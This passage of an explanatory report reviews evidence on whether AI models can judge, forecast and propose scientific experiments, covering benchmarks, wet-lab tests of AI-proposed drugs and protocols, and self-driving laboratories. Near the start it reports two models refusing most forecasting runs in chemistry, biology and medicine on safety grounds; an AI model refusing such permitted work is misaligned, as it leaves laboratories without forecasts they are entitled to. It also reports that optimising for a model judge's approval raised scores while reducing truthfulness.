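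Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine, so their scores are based on fewer tasks. A laboratory in these fields may sometimes get no forecast from them.

GPT-6 Astra did no better at its highest reasoning setting than at its medium one, though it took 4.8 times as long. In the less successful runs, agents often simulated a quantity that was easy to calculate but didn't determine the measured result.

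The models' rankings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). If three models all rank the same buffer first, their agreement may come from a shared but mistaken rule of thumb. Averaging several forecasts can cancel errors that differ between models, but not errors they have in common.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models' probability estimates instead of rankings. The researchers built 96,000 test cases from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. In each case, a model read up to 16 related results and estimated the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis.

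Half of the hypotheses had such support, so a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better. Yet when one hypothesis had support and another didn't, the models gave the supported one a higher probability about three times in four. Their probabilities were generally too low, though, and they changed them too much in response to each new result.

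Errors like these can change which requests a laboratory approves. If the assistant in the enzyme example put the probability of oxidation at 0.03 instead of 0.3, and that of clumping even lower, the gel would seem worth $60 instead of $600, and the laboratory would refuse to pay $100 for it.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor judgement. Igoe and colleagues rescaled a model's probabilities using cases with known answers, which made them almost as well calibrated as those of a model trained for the task. A laboratory could do the same once it has kept enough registered predictions and their outcomes.

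Training helped more, because it also made models better at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. The best trained version of a smaller open model scored 0.177. On a task of choosing experiments one after another, a trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. When Igoe and colleagues left one of the three areas of biology out of the training, good calibration carried over to that area, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not.

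### Recognising an unsound design

A good forecast is of little use if the experiment can't test its hypothesis. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this flaw before anyone runs the experiment. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each design was sound. They graded the models' answers against the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

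With an ordinary prompt, the models wrongly approved an average of 74.0% of unsound proposals. They recognised 91.8% of the sound ones, but mainly because they approved almost everything. When a stricter prompt told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of unsound proposals but recognised only 36.2% of sound ones.

Suppose a laboratory receives 100 requests, of which 30 are sound, and a model makes the same errors as in this study.

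| Reviewer | Sound requests passed (of 30) | Unsound requests passed (of 70) | Share of passed requests that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 28 | 52 | 35% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 22 | 25 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 20 | 19 | 51% |

An average model with an ordinary prompt is barely better than no review. With the strict prompt, a larger share of the requests it approves are good, but it rejects nearly two-thirds of the good requests. The best prompt also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 was among the better reviewers with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

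The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so some of their scores may reflect problems that no one could have found in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still passed 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. A system that looked up related literature also approved most of the unsound ones.

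Models do catch blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. So models are worth using to screen out gross mistakes, although a model's approval is weak evidence that a proposal has no subtler ones. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Current models may do better, but that needs testing.

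### What expert ratings are worth

Another approach is to test whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, where researchers clearly preferred one proposal in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

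Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The human figure also comes from unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and whose scorers felt confident after discussing their disagreements. Before the discussion and selection, estimated agreement was only 53%. So human reviewers would also find many ordinary choices between requests hard.

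Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' favourites may not have been the better ones. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models, written by either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

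| Average overall score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| After the work | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first, but lower afterwards. The later difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference was significant.

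The AI ideas' average novelty score also fell by about a point, while the human ideas' score hardly changed. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it less novel, so the first reviewers were probably too generous to the AI ideas.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so its ideas are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. The finding about reviewers is less dated. Most of the experts' scores before the work correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards. A laboratory shouldn't treat a high rating from people as proof that a request is good, or train an assistant only to get high ratings.

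### Small pilots

A small trial run may help if neither models nor experts can reliably judge an experiment by reading about it. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Research Preference Models* on an agent that writes machine-learning programs. The agent can write a program in minutes, but training a model with that program may take hours, so the agent has to choose which programs to run.

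Foster and colleagues first gave models pairs of programs that had already run and asked which had led to the better result. Using only the code and earlier results, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% to 67% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy rose to about 79% when it could run its own small trials for five minutes before answering, to 83% with half an hour, and to 84% with four hours. The test left out pairs with nearly equal results, which would have been harder to judge.

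The researchers then had the agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and run only one, over 24 hours on each of 20 tasks. In this part, a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, both wrote the programs and chose which one to run.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning alone | 0.711 |
| By reasoning after small pilots | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate, at no charge | 0.748 |

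Choosing experiments by reasoning alone achieved about 40% of the gain that running every candidate would have given, and adding pilots raised this to 70%. Both methods took about 15 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24. Their improvements over random choice were only just statistically significant.

A pilot can also mislead if it leaves out something the full experiment depends on. Pilots that used all the data predicted the full results better than those that used a sample. Removing the learning-rate schedule made the predictions much worse.

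For a wet lab, this suggests that an assistant with two promising designs should consider requesting a small pilot of each before a large version of either. The pilots should match the full experiment in the conditions most likely to affect the result, such as enzyme storage temperature. Whether they are worth running depends on how much they save, which can be little, since a gel with two samples takes almost as long as a gel with seven.

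### Spending an experimental budget

An assistant also needs to notice which uncertainty an experiment should resolve. Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DrugTargetWorld* with simulated medical databases. Each covered 54,000 imaginary people and 2,941 proteins, of which up to six caused heart disease. Other proteins only appeared to cause it, for example because the disease raised their levels. Nine models tried to identify the real causes in 20 such databases.

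The models could analyse the data for free and had a budget of $0, $450,000 or $2 million for simulated experiments. A $150,000 experiment on cells showed a protein's immediate effects. A $400,000 knockdown, which suppresses a protein in a living organism, showed its effects over five years.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with average scores of 40 and 35 out of 100. An experiment budget of $2 million raised their scores by only 0.13 and 0.07 points compared with no budget, although they spent more than 90% of the money. With the full budget they found 65% and 60% of the real causes, compared with 64% for both without any experiments.

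Across all nine models, experimental results changed the agents' conclusions in 59% of the runs in which agents received them. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the agents spent much of the money on the wrong questions. In 15 of the databases, the data alone could not distinguish a protein that was a real cause from its harmless partner, and the cause took effect only over several years. A knockdown could have shown which protein was the cause, but no agent in any run tested either one.

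The two leading models did better when a pair of proteins shared the same genetic signal, which is easier to notice. They tested the real cause in 14 of 24 such runs. In 16 runs, an agent ordered an experiment in the same step as its final answer, so the result came too late to use.

Each model made only one attempt at each combination of database and budget, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, spending the whole budget doesn't show that an assistant needed the money. A reviewer can ask which two explanations a proposed experiment would distinguish between, and why the existing data can't do so.

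### Where models now beat experts

The most favourable evidence comes from TasteVal's main test, in which models designed whole series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks typical of AI development, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote and ran the code. This separated the quality of the model's choices from its programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

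At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

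Newer models are better at telling which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, starting with GPT-4, which was 3% as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

The other studies don't show such a clear trend. In the wet-lab forecasting test, Claude Opus 5.5 and the older Claude Opus 5 were both in the better of two groups, while GPT-6.1 Sol and several other recent models were in the weaker one. The study could not distinguish between the models within either group. TASTE's margins of error are too wide to show much, and the published results for SoundnessBench and DrugTargetWorld don't cover the latest models.

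How the tasks were set up probably explains much of the difference between TasteVal and rTaste. In rTaste, models ranked their experiments before seeing any results. In TasteVal, they got a fast, accurate score after each experiment and could use it to design the next, so a poor first choice did little harm.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to ordinary research. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to use the scores. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Wet-lab experiments usually give slower and noisier feedback than either version of the test.

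The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a wet lab, where results often vary more between repeats, an assistant with this habit could have people spend time investigating effects that don't exist. The experiments it requests therefore need replicates, even if it doesn't ask for them.

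Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, or in any of the human solutions. The test therefore shows that models can be very efficient at adapting known methods, but not whether they can recognise a valuable experiment that breaks with those methods.

More thinking between experiments may also help when feedback is fast. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking when it would otherwise have been idle, and its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although this could be due to chance. The model also began to record numerical predictions before its experiments and to list the results that would make it stop an experiment early.

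## What happened when people ran experiments that AI systems proposed?

Most of the tests in the previous section scored models against existing results or used experiments that ran on a computer. A few research groups have run wet-lab experiments that AI systems proposed. Many of these experiments worked, but people usually picked them from a much longer list, so the success rates don't show how good a typical AI proposal is.

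The table covers four systems. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin suggested new uses for existing drugs. GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory protocol. Sony AI's Hakken predicted links between biological molecules.

| System and problem | Proposals | Who or what narrowed them down | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first round | 30 top-ranked drugs | Oncologists | 5 | 3 |
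| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, second round | A ranked list of drugs | Experts | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Ranked hypotheses | Experts | 3 drug targets | 2 |
| Robin, an eye disease | 30 drugs, then a second list | Robin's ranking, then people | 15 or 20 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5, DNA cloning | At least 57 protocols | The reagents in stock | 57 | The best of each of two types, on repeat |
| Hakken, ageing | 1.5 million links | Biologists | 3 | 2 |

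### Co-Scientist's tournament

Co-Scientist runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 models and uses separate agents to propose hypotheses, review them with the help of web searches, and rank them. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system can explore thousands of research directions and uses most of its computation to check hypotheses.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system ranks hypotheses in a process like a chess tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time, usually similar ones, and the winner takes points from the loser. If both are near the top, the agent first simulates a debate between scientists over several turns. Lower-ranked pairs get a single quick comparison.

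The points are Elo ratings, as in chess. In the standard version, a player 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time. New and highly ranked hypotheses get priority for matches, so a strong new hypothesis rises quickly. Another agent combines or rewrites the leading hypotheses, but each new version competes as a separate entry, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings of its own hypotheses rose on average as it kept working, but those ratings reflect only the model's own judgment. Experts also ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank at 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 that each system would average if all four were equally good. High ratings from a model can also be misleading. In a machine-learning study, *Selecting LLM-Generated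 Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that tuning a system for a model judge's approval raised its scores but sharply reduced the share of its claims that were true.

### Drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments. They chose acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, for laboratory tests and gave oncologists the 30 top-ranked drugs. The oncologists picked five, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment. An expert spent less than an hour writing the prompt for the leukaemia work and about three hours on the final review.

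Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib was very potent in most of the leukaemia cell lines and much less potent in a line of non-leukaemia cells. It is already used to treat metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer, so it was likely to harm some other kind of cancer cell.

In the second, harder round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback while it generated the list. Experts still chose which three drugs to test. Two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third, KIRA6, worked much better in some cells than in others.

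The next table gives the concentration of KIRA6, in nanomoles per litre, that produced half of its maximum effect. A lower number means the drug is more potent.

| Cell line | Concentration |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a cells as against the non-leukaemia cells. But it was less potent against HL-60 and MOLM-13 than against the non-leukaemia cells, so a dose strong enough to stop those cancers would probably harm healthy cells more. Whether this counts as a success depends on the threshold. A registered prediction that KIRA6 would be at least ten times as potent against leukaemia cells would have come true in one of four cell lines.

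Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may work best on leukaemias whose cells resemble stem cells, as KG-1a cells do. Checking this would require testing the drug on more cell lines of that kind.

They also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened one another's effects.

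### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to it. Experts chose three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked targets to pursue: a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases, and the proteins BRD4 and DNMT1.

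The team tested drugs against each target on organoids, tiny liver-like tissues they grew from human stem cells. They added each drug with TGFβ, a protein that triggers fibrosis (scarring). The drugs against histone deacetylases and BRD4 blocked fibrosis without poisoning the cells. The drug against DNMT1 didn't reduce fibrosis and was toxic.

Four of the five drugs worked, but three of those four were aimed at the same protein, BRD4. The success rate is 80% counting by drug and 67% counting by target. Counting by target is fairer, because three drugs against the same protein test one idea.

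Of the six cases, this study also comes closest to comparing the AI's choices with a human's. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, reviewed the literature and chose two other epigenetic targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. The drugs against them did not reduce fibrosis.

Two of the AI's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, which is weak evidence that the AI chose better. If exactly two of the five targets work, dividing them at random would put both on the AI's list 30% of the time. Peltz was also only one person, and his targets had to differ from the AI's, so the AI may already have taken the best options. There was evidence for choosing EZH2, since drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, but the organoids may behave differently from mice.

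### Robin's first request

Robin chose the experiment as well as the drugs. FutureHouse, an independent research laboratory, gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, and an earlier preprint, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, sets out the steps:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a test on cells.
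2. A model acting as judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared the ten in pairs. The winning test measured phagocytosis, which in this case is how well cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear waste.
3. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis.
4. The judge compared 300 random pairs of these drugs, out of 435 possible pairs, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking.
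5. People tested the top five candidates, one of which was a combination of two drugs.

The judge model ranked the candidates automatically, using instructions based on human preferences. The researchers had asked experts to choose between pairs of candidates, then used another model to turn those choices into the instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten.

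People also had to fill in the details of the request, because Robin writes an outline of an experiment rather than a protocol. Robin suggested feeding the cells fluorescent pieces of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. They took a concentration for each drug from the literature, choosing the highest if there were several. They treated the cells with the drugs for an hour, added the beads, waited three hours and measured how brightly each cell glowed. Robin analysed the data, following detailed instructions that people had written.

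### How the first results shaped the second

One drug, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. This wasn't very surprising, because one of the papers Robin found had already reported the effect in human eye cells.

Robin then requested RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of genes, to find out what Y-27632 does to the cells. The results showed that a gene called ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats, had become three times as active. Robin also requested tests of a new list of drugs, including ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis more than Y-27632 had.

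Ripasudil may have outperformed Y-27632 because the researchers used it at a higher dose, 100 micromoles per litre compared with 20. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer treatment.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the preprint, Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analyst found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account of the work from DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.89-fold for Robin and the same 1.75-fold for the human. An assistant that greatly overestimates a result will also overestimate the value of following it up, so it makes sense for somebody else to analyse the data before the laboratory considers the next request.

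### How many of Robin's candidates failed

The preprint's text doesn't give the number of failures, and the sources disagree about how many candidates people tested. Ghareeb and colleagues describe five in the first round and ten in the second. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten for the first round. The preprint's list of drug concentrations contains 20 treatments if the combination counts as one, which fits ten in each round.

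Y-27632 and ripasudil clearly worked. In a 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues also highlight KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' internal clock. Nobody presents the other 12 to 18 treatments as successes, so the success rate is 10% to 20%.

A rate of 10% could still be very good if very few drugs increase phagocytosis. But the researchers compared each drug with the solvent it came in, which shows whether the drug had an effect, not whether Robin's list was better than one an eye specialist could have written quickly.

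### Cloning protocols from GPT-5

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which people didn't filter GPT-5's proposals for scientific merit. GPT-5 had to improve cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put the product into bacteria, which copy it. The goal was to get more bacterial colonies carrying the right DNA from a fixed amount of starting DNA.

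In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction. Scientists ran them and gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round. They postponed any reaction that needed reagents the laboratory didn't have. In total, they tested 44 reactions and 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, and measured each one once.

The highest of 44 single measurements is likely to be an overestimate, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If all 44 reactions were equally good, the highest result would be about 2.2 standard errors too high. The team retested the top eight, and many showed smaller effects than before.

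The best confirmed reaction came from the fifth round and was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard protocol. It used two extra proteins, RecA and gp32, which seem to help matching DNA strands pair. Adding either protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard one, which is good evidence that the combination matters.

The other, much simpler improvement was to spin the bacteria down and remove half of the liquid before adding the DNA, which made that step 36 times as efficient. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold improvement across three repeats, most of it from the simpler change.

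OpenAI compared the results only with the standard protocol. It reports no trial in which human experts, or a program making random changes, had the same 57 attempts. It does mention that a heat-stable protein had earlier improved this type of reaction about 2.5-fold. That is almost the same as the gain from GPT-5's two proteins, although the conditions differed.

The improvements are also specific to this set-up, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new reaction to replace the simpler one for most purposes. Such gains may not carry over to related problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that in a robot-run project that optimised the production of one protein, only six of twelve other proteins were detectable.

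### Three predictions out of 1.5 million

Hakken shows how few of an AI system's predictions may ever be tested in a lab. In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) describe training the system on about seven million facts from the biomedical literature, such as that a certain drug prevents a certain disease. It predicts unpublished links and gives each one a probability. It also shows the chains of known facts that support a prediction, so that biologists can judge whether it makes sense.

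The system made 1.5 million predictions about ageing that passed its confidence threshold. The team reviewed batches of them with biologists and tested three in the laboratory. The experiments confirmed two: a link between the genes TP53 and BAMBI, and another between RAF1 and TNF.

The team therefore tested one in every 500,000 predictions. Even for predictions that biologists would select, two successes in three tests are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). The same interval applies to Co-Scientist's three fibrosis targets.

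### How much credit the experts deserve

Three of the five leukaemia drugs that oncologists picked from Co-Scientist's list of 30 worked, but this result doesn't show how much credit the AI deserves. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, five picked at random would have included three successes on average, so the credit would belong to the AI. If only four would have worked, a random five would have included 0.7 successes on average. Very good oncologists might still have found three, but most of the credit would then be theirs.

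Further tests could tell these stories apart:

| Additional drugs to test | What the results would show |
|---|---|
| A random selection from the AI's list | How much the experts' choice added |
| The AI's lowest-ranked candidates | Whether its ranking predicts success |
| A random selection of approved drugs | Whether its list is better than no list |
| Drugs that experts chose without seeing the list | Whether it improves on what experts would do anyway |

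The Co-Scientist and Robin studies report none of the first three comparisons. Peltz's two targets provide the last one, but on a very small scale. Such comparisons are easier to run on a computer, where Yang and Shi found that claims selected by a model did better than claims picked at random from the same pool.

Experts and an AI research assistant together found three active drugs, and the experts' part took a few hours. How much each contributed may not matter to a laboratory that only wants a new drug, but it matters a great deal to one considering approving requests without expert review, because none of the drug studies tested this.

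### Is a fair comparison too expensive?

Gottweis and colleagues argue that laboratory validation is so slow and demanding that doing it on a large scale "is infeasible". They chose a few areas of medical need instead. Their argument is good for animal studies and clinical trials but less convincing for tests on cells.

Suppose that 60% of the drugs an AI recommends would work in a cell test, compared with 10% of drugs picked at random. With five drugs from each group, the laboratory would have only a 22% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 15 from each group, the chance would be 74%. That takes 30 drugs, and FutureHouse tested 15 or 20 treatments in a single type of assay. But if only 30% of the AI's drugs would work, the laboratory would need more than 60 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

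An AI's hypotheses can also be tested without a new experiment, by asking it about results that exist but that it can't have seen. One group of microbiologists had worked out how certain packages of genes spread between species of bacteria, but hadn't published the answer. When they put the question to Co-Scientist, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This was a single question that the researchers had picked themselves, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

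Besold and colleagues used a version of this method with far more cases. They trained their model on links in the literature by 2020 and checked its predictions against links that appeared later. This test wrongly marks a true prediction as false if nobody has studied it yet. The score therefore partly measures how well the model predicts what scientists will choose to study, and it may penalise the most original ideas.

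### Failures are harder to find

A laboratory whose AI-proposed drugs all fail has little reason to publish the results. Suppose many laboratories each test three such drugs, every drug has a 20% chance of working, and a laboratory publishes only if at least one works. About half of the laboratories would publish, and the average success rate in their papers would be 41%, about twice the true rate.

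The same bias may affect the assistants, because they learn from the published literature. Gottweis and colleagues list poor access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes measuring the problem by giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the outcomes, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. The paper predicts that the models will be too optimistic about trials that failed, but it reports no results.

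Until somebody runs such a test, a laboratory's own records are a better guide than published success rates, provided that it keeps the failures.

### From cells to patients

All the drug tests used cells or organoids, and these early tests are fairly easy to pass. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* treats the leukaemia results as evidence for the hypotheses that people tested, but not that the drugs help patients. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both say their candidates still need preclinical and clinical testing. FutureHouse says the same about ripasudil, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

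The design of a cell test can also make it easier for a drug to succeed than it would be in a patient. In the liver study, the organoids received each drug at the same time as the protein that causes scarring. The experiment therefore tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but many patients already have it when they first see a doctor.

Binimetinib was among the most impressive drugs in the leukaemia cells, but an earlier clinical trial had found that it did little by itself for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to untreated patients, in whom it might work better. Another test on the same cell lines could not show whether it does. A useful next step would be to request an experiment that compares cells from untreated and relapsed patients, and to list the disappointing trial among the request's observations.

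## What do self-driving laboratories show about when to ask a person?

In the drug studies, people chose experiments from the AI's list and ran them. A self-driving laboratory leaves both jobs to machines. Some have tested thousands of samples without anyone approving each one. The cases where these laboratories still needed a person are a good guide to which requests an AI research assistant can't avoid.

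### How a closed loop works

In a closed loop, each result helps determine the next experiment. Suppose the biochemist wants a buffer that keeps the enzyme active in the fridge, and has a robot that can mix buffers.

1. People set the menu, the goal and the limits. The robot may combine seven pH values, five salt concentrations and four amounts of glycerol, which makes 140 possible buffers. The goal is the highest activity after a night at 4 °C, and the limit is 40 runs.
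2. A statistical model predicts how much activity the enzyme would keep in each untested buffer. It predicts 60% for buffer A, give or take 5 points, and 50% for buffer B, give or take 20.
3. A selection rule picks the next buffer. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 65 for A and 70 for B. It picks B, which looks worse but might turn out much better than predicted.
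4. Software converts the choice into volumes. The robot mixes the buffer, stores the enzyme in it overnight and measures the activity.
5. The model takes in the result. If the enzyme keeps only 42% of its activity in B, the model lowers its predictions for similar buffers, and A is probably next.

The loop then repeats from the prediction step until it has used its 40 runs. In some newer laboratories, a language model does the predicting and choosing, without a separate statistical model.

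### Approving a menu in advance

The biochemist has already agreed that all 140 buffers are safe, affordable and relevant to the goal, so nobody has to justify testing a particular one. A bad choice wastes only one of the 40 runs.

The same reasoning applied on a much larger scale when GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the goal as making a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. They used cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of bacteria that have been broken open, instead of with living cells.

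GPT-5 chose how much of each listed reagent to add. Software then checked the volumes, the stock and the controls, and rejected any design that the robots couldn't run. Over six rounds in six months, the robots ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed, containing 29,527 different mixtures.

Reviewing each mixture for one minute would have taken 492 hours and cost more than the experiments. The ingredients for one mixture, tested in four wells, cost about 13 cents at the prices of the best earlier recipe. A minute of a technician's time costs 83 cents at the rate in the enzyme example.

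In the first three rounds, the team had a language model play a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a laboratory) and criticise and score the designs. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when nobody scored the designs. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the team also improved the materials and GPT-5's tools between rounds.

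GPT-5's cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe's $698. People deserve some of the credit. The laboratory's standard protocol used less cell extract and DNA than the published recipe, and these ingredients account for most of the cost. By the paper's figures, this difference explains more than a third of the saving. Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and the DNA halfway through, then gave GPT-5 web access and the published recipe.

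A closed-loop laboratory can tolerate frequent failures. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating ingredients. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and that only 30% produced the intended material. It still made 36 of its 57 target materials because it could try several recipes for each one.

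### Loops that test hypotheses

A menu can also cover hypotheses if they all have the same form. Adam, the yeast robot, searched for the unidentified genes that encode 13 enzymes. Every hypothesis paired one gene with one enzyme, and every test measured growth, so people could approve the method once. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam could start up to 1,000 growth experiments a day. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. The design required people only to supply yeast strains and consumables.

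Its successor, Eve, screened potential drugs. The plan was for Eve to test compounds from its library until it had enough hits, retest the hits, and then use their chemical structures to choose what to test next. King regards Eve as the origin of the modern self-driving laboratory. *Genesis* (2024) reports that Eve's way of selecting compounds beat standard screening in an economic model. Eve's most significant finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant ones.

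Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have since added language models to Eve. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses linking amino acids in yeast to traits such as resistance to caffeine. The published results cover nine, including one about a related compound that the system proposed after seeing earlier results. The system answered one of the nine from data it already had, which saved an experiment.

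Three of the nine supplements changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction, three changed it in the opposite direction, and three had no clear effect. So the system predicted the direction of clear effects no better than chance, although six cases are too few to judge its accuracy. The system used an old model, GPT-4o, to design the experiments.

People at this laboratory made the stock solutions, moved some plates by hand and carried data between machines that weren't networked. They also checked every experimental plan for safety, so the laboratory had approved the type of experiment in advance but not the individual plans.

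### An experiment that was allowed but not worth running

Some of the experiments that a menu allows may be pointless. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, October 2026) describes a laboratory in which one AI agent rejected a pointless experiment before it ran.

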